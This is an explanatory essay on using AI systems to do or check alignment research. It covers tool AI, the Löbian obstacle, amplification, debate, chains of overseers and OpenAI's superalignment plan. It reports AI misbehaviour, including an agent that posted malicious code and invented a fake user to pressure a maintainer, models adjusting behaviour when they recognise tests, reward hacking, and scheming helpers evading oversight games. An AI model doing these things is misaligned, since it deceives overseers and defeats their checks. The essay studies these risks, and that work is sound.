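Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. The program is not built to maximise anything in the world, so deceiving the driver would serve no purpose.

Karnofsky called this kind of program a tool and contrasted it with an agent. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool describes it to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives that also scored well. Programmers can therefore turn an agent into a tool by replacing the second step, if they can separate it from the first. Karnofsky believed that they could do so in nearly all existing software, and that people should expect AGI to work the same way.

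He distinguished the tool from an oracle, a system confined to answering questions. He wrote that people discussing oracles tended to assume either a hostile AI trapped in a box or one carefully designed to want to help. His tool would not want anything. It might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would not deceive anyone on purpose. If he was right, people would get honesty, the condition Good had worried about, without having to make the machine docile.

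### Using the tool to study safety

Karnofsky briefly proposed asking a tool-AGI for help with safety. He wrote that it could probably be "helpful enough in thinking through this problem" to make any earlier work on Friendliness theory moot. People could inspect its reasoning and predictions, and safely test any goal they might later want to give an agent.

The idea goes back to a phone call and six weeks of emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published. Jaan Tallinn was a programmer who supported the work of the institute (SIAI). On the call, Karnofsky said there was a good chance that new tools for thinking about AGI design would overtake the institute's work before AGI existed. On 15 June he wrote that a team with a powerful AI could turn to "studying the same questions SIAI is currently studying" and very quickly get much further. On 21 June he suggested that a specialised "philosopher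 AI" might be enough.

Karnofsky made these remarks in an argument about whether a charity deserved money, and they do not amount to a research plan. He did not explain how people would recognise a correct theory of Friendliness if the tool displayed one. But he asked less of the machine than Good had, because it would give advice about a different system and might not need to be generally intelligent.

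He told Tallinn that a tool would be "enormously dangerous" because it would help its users get whatever they wanted, and he worried most about someone using it to take over the world.

### What a planner has to model

Yudkowsky (2012) replied for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, starting from a few lines of code that Karnofsky had sent to Tallinn as a sketch. The program turns the user's request into a scoring function U. It uses a prediction function f to estimate the outcome of every possible action A from the data D, then reports the action with the highest U(f(A, D)) to the user.

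Yudkowsky called four components of this sketch "magical", meaning that nobody had said how they worked. The machine has to understand what the user wants, predict what each action would do to the world, find good plans without examining them all, and explain the plan it chose to a human.

The search is harder than the sketch suggests, because even Google Maps does not check every route. Yudkowsky's example was Rubik's Cube. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution, but it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. A planner that improves on human efforts at such problems must do original computer science and write its own code. It will also return a good plan that its methods happened to find, rather than the best plan.

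Tallinn had been most concerned about the prediction function. He worried that a machine asked an extremely hard question might take over more computers to work out the answer. Karnofsky replied that prediction is only a calculation on fixed data, and that people can imagine the consequences of an act without performing it. This is a good answer for a program that runs a known formula, but a weaker one for a program that must invent and run new programs, because somebody then has to make sure that those are harmless too.

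### Advice that nobody can evaluate

A displayed plan can become dangerous when it is reported to the user. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, might recommend a pawn move, but its full reason would be a tree of billions of positions. An AI might likewise recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and Yudkowsky pointed out that people could not work out whether the protein would fold as predicted. They could at least make some and test it in a laboratory before giving it to a patient, but few plans for the whole world allow such a trial.

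The obvious remedy, requiring plans that people can understand, creates new problems because the machine must then choose its explanations by their effect on the reader. In an example that Yudkowsky took from a forum commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient then commits suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the programmers instead reward good outcomes rather than accurate beliefs, the machine may tell people something false because believing it will lead to an outcome the machine scores as good. Neither case requires a machine that wants to escape or take control. Yudkowsky concluded that telling a machine to only make suggestions is "just more English" until somebody turns it into mathematics that works.

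Karnofsky answered in the comments with a more precise proposal, based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of a general agent. A program would compute AIXI's best policy but contain no code for carrying it out. Fixed procedures, with no goal of their own, would print the policy in readable form and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the program and run it again if the policy looked destructive, or carry out the policy by other means if it looked safe. They would automate more only once the program reliably produced good policies.

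Yudkowsky objected that AIXI might represent the world in terms that no person would recognise, so a simple printing procedure would have nothing readable to print. Describing a plan's effects also requires knowing which effects people care about, because a list of every effect would never end. A plan to free up computer storage might erase everybody's music, and a machine that did not know that people value music might not mention this.

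Karnofsky replied that software developers solve such problems all the time. He could not read Google Maps' internal calculations, but he could learn what he needed from the route map. Yudkowsky thought the comparison with Google Maps proved little about a machine as complex as a brain, and the two left the matter there. Karnofsky had the stronger argument about method, since people learn a great deal from running a program and looking at the results. But nobody can check advice about a machine that does not exist yet in the way a driver can check a route against the road.

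### "What AI should we build?"

Yudkowsky also wrote that if people had an AI that was reliably good at philosophy, they could just ask it "What AI should we build?" He therefore considered building such an AI as hard as the whole problem of Friendly AI. Deep Blue's programmers understood what winning meant and how its search led to wins, even though they did not know which moves it would play. Nobody has a comparable understanding of how to reach correct answers in ethics or decision theory, so nobody could write a program and know that it would find them.

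This means that building a safe question-answerer is itself alignment work. Yudkowsky said he would want mostly the same team for it as for an agent, because both need a model of the world and a way to find out what the user means. A machine might still help with narrower questions, where people can recognise progress.

### Ten thousand pages

Suppose a company asks a tool of the kind Karnofsky described to produce a safe design for a stronger system. The tool, which is not trying to deceive anyone, displays a ten-thousand-page design and stops.

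The company has to trust that the tool scored designs on what the staff meant by "safe". If the tool counted any system that caused no harm during testing as safe, the winning design may behave well only during the tests. The staff must also trust the tool's predictions about the stronger system, without having such a system to check them against. And because the tool examined only a tiny fraction of possible designs, they must trust that it did not miss far better ones.

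Next, somebody has to read the design, which would take one engineer 250 working days at 40 pages a day. A hundred engineers could split the pages and finish in three days, but none of them might notice that an assumption on page 300 conflicts with a step on page 8,000. So the staff ask for a twenty-page summary, and must trust that the tool left out only what does not matter. They can question it about anything odd, but the answers come from the same model of the world as the design. If that model wrongly implies that the stronger system will accept correction, the design, the summary and the answers will be consistent with one another but wrong.

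Karnofsky would tell the company to build small versions and test them. This would catch many mistakes, though perhaps not those that appear only in the full-strength version. His doubts about Friendliness theory also apply here. If he would not bet the world on an argument that 100 experts had checked, he should not bet it on a much longer one from a machine, unless the tests provide the missing evidence.

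### Asking for the goal, and asking an oracle

Yudkowsky had himself earlier proposed putting a question to a machine. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would not really help him. Yudkowsky wanted the first powerful AI to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be, and to act where those wishes agree. Its programmers would not have to settle what is good. They could even have the machine work out what code a Friendly AI should have according to humanity's extrapolated wishes.

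The machine would thus supply the goal, but people would have to work out how to control it beforehand. Yudkowsky wrote that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", because the first program must already answer extremely complex questions well. He thought the hardest part was designing a framework that would keep a self-modifying AI from wiping out humanity, and he left that to the programmers. Karnofsky hoped a tool would help with that part too.

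The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed both oracles and tools in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He observed that anyone able to build an oracle that could answer any question in ordinary language could probably also build an AI with a decent grasp of human intentions. He also thought that an explicitly agent-like design could make a superintelligence more predictable, which is nearly the opposite of Karnofsky's view.

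Restricting an oracle's answers could make it safer, but would also make it less useful. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, mentions a system that reports only whether a theorem has a proof in set theory. Such a system might be safe to build, but the entry adds that nobody can see how to use it to save the world.

### When language models became agents

Karnofsky later changed his mind about part of this. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, 2016), he said that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, might make effective agents much easier to build than effective tools. He also thought that modern methods made it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its answers, though he still saw some potential in tools.

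The first chatbots built on language models looked rather like tools, because they returned text and a person decided what to do with it. Developers then put the models in a loop, in which an ordinary program runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and prompts the model for the next step. In her talk *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, Helen Toner describes agents as a continuation of the same branch of technology that produced GPT-1.

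Tallinn had warned of such a loop in 2011, when he pointed out that anyone could turn an oracle into an agent by attaching a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried it for the next action. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps does not drive a car unless somebody connects the two, which was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Connecting language models to systems that act has been both easy and tempting. One reason, which Yudkowsky had given in his reply, is that asking a person to approve each step is often more trouble than the advice is worth. Cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs buy shares without human approval.

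Removing the loop does not turn a language model into Karnofsky's tool, because he assumed that programmers could write the display step separately, with no goal behind it. In a language model, the same trained network produces both the plan and the explanation, so training shapes both. The models that Greenblatt tested overstated their work in written reports, a task that involves only display.

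Yudkowsky's side was also wrong about some things. Language models understand requests and explain themselves in ordinary words much better than his talk of "magical" components suggested. That makes them more useful for alignment research, but most people who want to automate this research now want agents, because if a tool only suggests experiments, a person has to run every one.

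## Chains of helpers: letting each system check or design the next

The company with the ten-thousand-page design was trying to go from a tool to a much stronger system in one step. It could bootstrap instead, using each system to help design or check a slightly better one. That is a more modest request than Good's, but people would be relying on every helper in the chain and on its judgement of the next.

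Researchers have taken two very different approaches to this idea, and Paul Christiano worked on both. Mathematicians at MIRI asked whether a perfectly logical machine could ever have good grounds for approving its successor, while researchers at OpenAI looked for a way to train each model with the help of the previous one.

### Why a theorem prover cannot approve its equal

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Christiano helped refine the work at a MIRI workshop in November 2012.

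Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved, in some formal theory T, that the act is safe, and it is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't check the successor's future acts one at a time, because if it could predict them all, it would already be as smart as the successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015) calls this the Vingean principle. The agent therefore has to reason in general terms. It knows that the successor will do only what T proves safe. To conclude that those acts really are safe, it must prove in T, for every act, "if T proves that this act is safe, then it is safe".

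That sounds harmless, but the logician Martin Löb had shown in 1955 that a theory can almost never prove such a thing about itself. Löb's theorem is that if a theory T proves "if A is provable in T, then A", then T proves A. With □A standing for "A is provable in T":

if T ⊢ (□A → A), then T ⊢ A.

A proof system therefore cannot trust itself about a statement "except when it already knows the answer" (*Formalizing the presumption of independence*, 2022).

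The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "if T proves S, then A", and assume that T proves "if T proves A, then A". Working inside T, suppose that T proves S. Then T proves "if T proves S, then A", because that sentence is S. T also proves that it proves S, so T proves A, and by the assumption A is true. This shows within T that if T proves S, then A, so T has proved S. T therefore also proves that it proves S, and from these two results it proves A.

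For the agent, let A be "it is safe to drain the reactor's cooling water". If the agent could prove the general statement about all acts, Löb's theorem would let it prove A, and also that every other act is safe. Its safety rule would then permit anything. An agent with a sound theory can't prove the general statement, so it can't approve the successor, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. The agent has to reject the successor even though the two are equally reliable.

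A theory can be used to justify trusting a weaker one, though. If we start with a theory T₀ and add the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, we get a stronger theory, T₁. Doing the same to T₁ gives T₂, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₅₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₄₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₄₈. After fifty steps the chain reaches an agent that reasons in T₀, and no weaker theory is left in the sequence. Starting with a stronger theory only delays this. Each successor also accepts fewer proofs than the system that built it, which is a problem if each system is meant to design a more capable one.

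### Trust without proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found some technical ways around the obstacle, but thought these only partly resolved the underlying puzzle. Limiting the agent to short proofs does not remove the obstacle, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead changes the standard assumptions about knowledge and belief that create the obstacle.

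Giving up certainty has been more fruitful. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. Assuming that it will later give a statement a probability above 95%, it gives that statement, roughly speaking, a probability of at least 95% now. This doesn't hold for paradoxes such as "my future self will give this sentence a probability below one half", where no future belief could be right.

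Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, extended the idea to agents that choose whatever they estimate has the highest expected value. They proved that such an agent has no incentive to rewrite itself, provided that its results depend only on how it behaves and that its separate decisions don't interfere with one another. Of the second condition, they write that in one of their proofs the agent trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. They then try more limited assumptions, and say that theorems of this kind are still far from giving practical advice. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), on self-improving language models, settles for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

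A company can still build a chain of neural networks, because language models do not act only on proofs and developers release them after tests known to be fallible. MIRI doubted that real agents would rely entirely on proofs, but studied proofs because they were the best formal model of abstract reasoning it had.

For the same reason, a complete solution to the Löbian obstacle would not make a chain of networks safe. The agent in the theorem knows its successor's rule exactly, because it wrote the rule. Nobody can write down the rule that a trained network follows, so the mathematicians assume the knowledge that developers most need to obtain. Self-trust also does not guarantee good aims, since an agent of the kind Demski and colleagues describe would preserve a bad goal as faithfully as a good one.

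### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a chain for trained networks. They started from the fact that developers can train a model only if they can tell how well it is doing. If the question is which of two designs for a city's transit system is better, a person's snap judgement may be poor, and the real results won't be in for ten years. A person might still be able to break the question up. Their method, iterated amplification, goes as follows:

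1. A person takes a question and splits it into parts, such as what each design would cost, whom it would serve and what could go wrong.
2. Copies of the current model answer the parts.
3. The person combines these into an answer to the whole question.
4. Developers train the model to give the combined answer directly. The improved model then supplies the copies in step 2, and the cycle begins again.

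At first the model answers at random, so the person does all the work and the model learns only what a person can answer alone. The person can then delegate those easy questions to the model and answer slightly harder ones, which the model learns next. A person working with several copies of the model stays a little ahead of any single copy, and the model keeps learning to match this team as it improves. To save the person's time, a separate model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines the answers.

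Nobody has to supply a measure of a good answer, because the standard is implicit in how the person splits questions and weighs the parts. This would suit questions about alignment, which have no answer key. The method does require a person working with several copies of the model to do better than one copy alone, but the improvement can be inefficient. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the model still has something to learn from.

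The 2018 experiments used five puzzles with known answers. In one, the model received a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item would be after, say, 40 shuffles. This splits into two easier questions: where the item is after 20 shuffles, and where an item starting from there would be after 20 more. In another, it had to find the distance between two points in a network. The model learned all five puzzles, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers. Training took about twice as much computation per question but needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while the ordinary method needed tens of millions of correct answers.

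However, a short program did the splitting in place of a person, so the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real questions, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. They did show that the loop can be stable, since the model didn't drift into nonsense on these puzzles, as it might well have when learning from a team made up largely of itself.

More recent evidence on splitting tasks is discouraging for safety questions. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which splitting tasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks brought out what a conversation was about but lost the question of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Checking whether a successor is scheming is the same kind of task. The paper leaves open which tasks people can usefully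 split and how to keep the purpose of the check intact when they do.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AI systems, each trained to win, argue against each other in front of a human judge. In their example, one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument, chosen by opponents who are both looking for weak points, rather than consider everything that bears on the choice. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, in theory a judge who could check only problems in the class NP (those with quickly checkable solutions) could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect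 play in long board games. The paper's one experiment used pictures of handwritten digits, with a simple image classifier as the judge. The classifier saw only a few pixels of each picture, and letting debaters choose them raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

Debaters can lie in sentences but not by revealing pixels. The original theory also allowed the honest debater an impractical amount of computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules that let the honest side win with a manageable number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more.

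Experiments with language models give debate some support. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes several in which judges did better with two debaters than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' mistakes came from advisers who obscured the relevant evidence. Good had in mind something close to the single adviser, so these results are a reason to prefer two machines to one.

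Debate helps less when the judge is a model, as most judges in a long chain would be. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people judged debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Weaker language models had no comparable gain in most settings, and in some they did worse after the debate than before. The set-up seems to matter. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more hopeful, as its title indicates, about a set-up in which a weak judge sees a proposed answer and a critic's argument, then scores the answer for training.

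*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a method in which the two systems work through their differences step by step until they agree. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest judges by 6.3% on average and made stronger judges 2.8% to 3.7% worse. A weak judge finds it easier to verify an agreed conclusion than to judge a debate between two skilled systems. But if both systems are scheming, they may easily agree on a false answer, leaving the judge without an opponent to expose it.

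### The arithmetic of a chain

A chain of good checks can still be unreliable, because every step has to hold. If each step independently has a 99% chance of holding, a 50-step chain holds with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. At 95% per step, a 20-step chain holds about 36% of the time. For a 50-step chain to hold 90% of the time, each step would need to be about 99.8% reliable. Showing that a procedure is that reliable takes roughly 1,500 trials without a failure, but a company builds each successor only once.

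Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this in their puzzles. At each new level of difficulty, the team was slightly less accurate than the model had been at the level below, because each harder answer required several correct easier answers.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often such a chain would succeed. They had language models play games in which a "Houdini" tries to evade a "Guard", and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games in eleven. In one game the Guard looks for a backdoor hidden in a program. In another, called Wargames, the Guard monitors an AI trying to escape from a fictional company. They then calculated success rates for a chain in which each overseen system becomes the next Guard. With a final system 400 points above the first Guard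 in general ability, the rates were 51.7% for judging debates, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden killer), 10.0% for finding backdoors and 9.4% for Wargames.

Smaller steps don't simply solve the problem. They make each check easier, but they also add checks that can fail. Imagine a game that favours the Guard by 400 points when both players are equally capable, and in which skill rises point for point with general ability. The final system is again 400 points above the first Guard. The formula that Engels and colleagues use then gives these odds:

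| Steps | Chance that one step holds | Chance that all hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |

Two steps are best here, and going from two to four gives back most of the gain.

The measured percentages are of little use for predicting how a real chain would perform, because the hidden backdoors were often obvious to human readers, the escapes were only role-played, and the players included GPT-4o, which developers have long since surpassed. But the results did depend heavily on the task, so a company that checked successor systems mainly by debate could face very different odds from one that checked them mainly by reading their code.

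### Whether mistakes survive

Multiplying the chances of success at each step assumes that one failure ruins everything after it. This is right for some failures. If the twelfth system in a chain is scheming, its approval of the thirteenth is worthless, and it has a motive to pass on its own aims. But the assumption is too pessimistic for ordinary mistakes, because people can find them and go back. If each step has a 5% chance of introducing a flaw, and an audit before the next step catches four flaws out of five, only 1% of steps pass on a flaw. A chain of 20 steps then has about an 82% chance of passing on no flaws, up from 36% without audits.

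An auditor has to notice what the helper missed, so one with the same blind spots adds little. If shared weaknesses make the steps tend to succeed or fail together, the chance that all of them hold is higher than the product of their individual chances, but the failures that do happen will be harder to catch.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether a fault grows as models train on their predecessors' output. They gave a model a trait such as sycophancy, contempt for humanity or a superstitious faith in luck, trained another on what it wrote, and repeated this over many generations. When each generation started from the original model, the trait mostly stayed level or faded. In one set of 270 runs, it grew in only 12. It grew reliably when a single model was repeatedly trained to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's.

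Starting afresh each time therefore looks like an easy precaution, but traits that do not grow can still last. With enough training data, some persisted for at least 20 generations, so a fault in the first helper could turn up in the twentieth without anyone making a new mistake. Roe and colleagues used fairly small models, and they were not trying to make each generation more capable, which is the purpose of a chain of helpers.

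Selecting for capability introduces another kind of drift. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) considered an automated gate, such as a set of tests or an AI reviewer, that accepts or rejects each update to a system. They proved that, in general, no gate can accept every improvement and reject every other update. Their proof constructs an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. Letting the gate make random choices doesn't solve the problem. A strict enough gate can still keep out bad updates, but it will also reject some good ones.

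If the gate tests a limited number of candidates for a limited time, it can be exactly right about the score it measures. But Moser and colleagues also constructed a chain of updates in which every step raises that score and lowers the system's true quality. Auditing each step with the same score would show steady progress. They built these cases to prove a theorem, and real chains might never include one so extreme. Reward hacking is a milder, related problem that developers see all the time, and it was central to a warning Christiano gave in 2026.

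### Christiano's warning

Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. In November 2026, just after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, hosted by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano told the audience there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) gives Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own are in control and anybody who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

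His reason was that developers train these systems by rewarding high scores, which is different from teaching them to help people, and more capable models are learning to game the grading. He cited a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code to a public software site to complete a task. When the software's human maintainer got in the way, the agent invented another user to argue that the code was acceptable. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, also reports from the lectures that AI systems can recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to be looking for.

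Both habits would do damage at every link of a chain. Developers approve the next system based on its test results, and a helper that has learned to please graders may be running those tests.

The same month, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano roughly estimated the risk of a takeover within a year at closer to 10% than 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down. These are one person's judgements, though few people have worked on the problem for longer. He expected fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and the remaining hope was that AI systems would find the solution themselves during the intelligence explosion.

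That repeats Good's proviso with a chain of machines instead of one. The most important steps would also come when systems are replacing one another fastest and people have the least time to audit each one. Christiano wanted the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argued, a rival could steal the technology partway through, and competition could then keep the companies from slowing down even if they saw their models going wrong.

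## OpenAI's plan to build an automated alignment researcher, 2022 to 2024

In 2026 Christiano was left hoping that AI systems would find the solution themselves, which had been company policy at OpenAI a few years earlier. Between 2022 and 2024 OpenAI planned to build a machine that would do alignment research, and it gave the project staff, a deadline and a budget. The team closed before it had built the machine, so the episode is poor evidence on whether such a machine would give good answers. We can learn more from it about what developers would have to get right first, and whether a company will pay for that work.

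### From an essay to a company plan

Leike, then head of OpenAI's alignment team, set out the idea in his essay of March 2022. He borrowed the start-up term "minimal viable product", the simplest version of a product that is still useful. Here it meant an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the work of aligning more capable ones. With such a system, people would not need to solve every future alignment problem in advance. They could also get round the shortage of researchers, because a company can buy computing power more easily than it can find talent.

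Leike anticipated the objection that people might be unable to judge a machine's proposals. He replied that they would then be unable to judge human proposals either, so progress would stall whoever had the ideas. This is a fair point about how hard proposals are to evaluate, but a weaker one about whether to trust their source. People rarely suspect a colleague of wanting a safety proposal to fail, and a machine could submit far more proposals than a colleague could.

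*Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022), by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, made the idea the last of three stages in OpenAI's plan. In the first stage, developers train models on human feedback. OpenAI had already done this with InstructGPT, using about 20,000 hours of feedback, and people preferred the result to a model a hundred times larger. In the second, called scalable oversight, models help people judge models' work. One model wrote criticisms of its own summaries, and people who read the criticisms found 50% more flaws on average. In the third, models do more and more of the alignment research while people review it.

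The plan depended on the belief that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", which researchers still dispute. OpenAI also argued that the first system need only match human researchers in the relevant fields, and that such a "narrower" system should be easier to align than one much smarter than people. Language models seemed a good starting point because they had been trained on a lot of text about human values and, after that initial training, had no goals of their own, which made them somewhat like Karnofsky's tool.

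Leike, Schulman and Wu acknowledged that an AI assistant's subtle biases could grow when people relied on it for evaluation. They also conceded the critics' point about circularity, that the least capable model able to help with alignment research might be too dangerous to use unless it was already aligned.

### Four years and a fifth of the computers

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. OpenAI admitted that it had no way to control a superintelligent AI, and gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over that period, compute being the processing power used to train and run AI models. The team would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then run it on vast amounts of compute to align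 far more capable systems.

In episode 24 of the podcast AXRP (2023), Leike said that once the team had trained this researcher, they would ask it how to align superintelligence. This is close to what Good had proposed, except that people would be asking a machine roughly as capable as themselves about a much more capable one. Leike told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the approach was "pretty likely going to work".

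The team first had to make the researcher trustworthy, which the announcement divided into three jobs. They would train it, partly through scalable oversight. They would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the network. Finally, they would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether their methods detected them. This is a good test of known dangers, but the team could only plant faults that somebody had thought of.

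Human-level ability is a modest aim for one copy of a system, but the plan called for a great many copies. If 10,000 copies each wrote one paper a month, the roughly 600 people whom Transformer counted in the field in 2025 would each have to review about 17 papers a month, even if they all gave up their own research. OpenAI said that a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community. Much of the output would therefore need review, so the plan needed AI reviewers as well as AI researchers.

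### GPT-4 explains GPT-2's neurons

Two months before the announcement, OpenAI's researchers had tried to automate one piece of alignment work, interpretability research. Researchers in this field study what happens inside a neural network, partly in the hope of catching a model that deceives people. They used to do this by examining by hand what made individual neurons respond, which is impractical for a network with billions of parts.

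Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to explain neurons in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. GPT-4 received passages of text along with how strongly a neuron responded to each word, and wrote a short explanation, such as that the neuron responds to similes. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's responses to text, and a program scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the real responses.

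OpenAI published GPT-4's explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. The vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4 explained neurons less well than people did. Just over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8 out of 1, and most of the neurons they described were not very interesting. Scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its explanations, and when a more capable model did the explaining. But the method worked poorly on models larger than GPT-2, which are the ones people most need to understand.

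A good score did not guarantee a good explanation either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, a follow-up from later in 2023, tested whether a neuron responded to everything its explanation covered and nothing else, and whether changing the neuron changed how the model handled that concept. Even the top-scoring explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the causal effect they described. Bills and colleagues had shown that a machine could do a great deal of alignment research cheaply. But their score measured how well an explanation predicted a neuron's responses, and a reader could easily have taken a high score to mean that somebody understood the neuron.

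### Weak teachers and strong students

The team's best-known experiment studied how to supervise a machine more capable than its supervisor. Nobody had a superhuman machine to test, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a strong model in place of the superhuman machine.

Burns and colleagues wanted to know whether a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels would learn the intended task or copy the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a fluent French speaker is given sentences that a beginner has marked as right or wrong. The speaker might realise that the marks are about grammar and judge new sentences far better than the beginner could, or might learn to repeat the beginner's mistakes. The researchers hoped the model would do the first, because the supervisor would then only have to draw out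 what the model already knew.

They trained a weak model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Next they trained a strong "student" on those labels. To find out how well the strong model could have done, they also trained a copy of it on correct answers, and called that result the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

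If the weak model gets 60% of questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than the weak model that supervised it, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as the ceiling model despite the poor labels.

The measure is relative, so it can mislead. With a ceiling of only 70%, a student scoring 68% would have a PGR of 0.8, higher than in the first example, even though it makes more mistakes. A high PGR shows only that little of the model's ability at that task was lost, not that the model is safe.

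On 22 language tasks, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2. Burns and colleagues then changed the training to also reinforce the student's confidence in its own answers, even where they disagreed with the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

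The method did worse on chess puzzles, where students of the weakest supervisors recovered almost nothing. Here the team tried bootstrapping, in which the weak model taught a slightly stronger one, which taught a third, which taught the strongest. This helped a good deal in chess, but only slightly on the language tasks in early trials, and not at all in the third test.

That third test was the closest to real alignment work. To train a chatbot on human feedback, developers first build a reward model that predicts which of several answers people will prefer. Students trained on a weak reward model's preferences usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Training them first on the conversations, without any ratings, added 10 to 20 percentage points. The team reached 30 to 40% only by also stopping the training at the best moment, which they found using correct answers that nobody supervising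 a superhuman machine would have.

The timing matters because, when the gap between the two models was large, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it picked up the supervisor's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later reached a similar conclusion mathematically, finding that the student's success is limited mainly by the weak model's quality and by too much training on its labels.

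### When the student knows what the teacher thinks

An experiment in the paper's appendix is more worrying than the chess results. Burns and colleagues added the weak model's answer to every question, so the student could easily copy it. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence method. In the French example, this is like showing the fluent speaker the beginner's mark beside each new sentence and finding that the speaker mostly repeats it.

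Future models may be in much the same position, because they learn from human writing and are likely to be very good at predicting what people will say. A model trained on human judgements could then repeat what its supervisors believe instead of reporting the information it has. It would fail the condition of honesty even if it had no plan to work against anyone, and its supervisors would find its answers unusually convincing.

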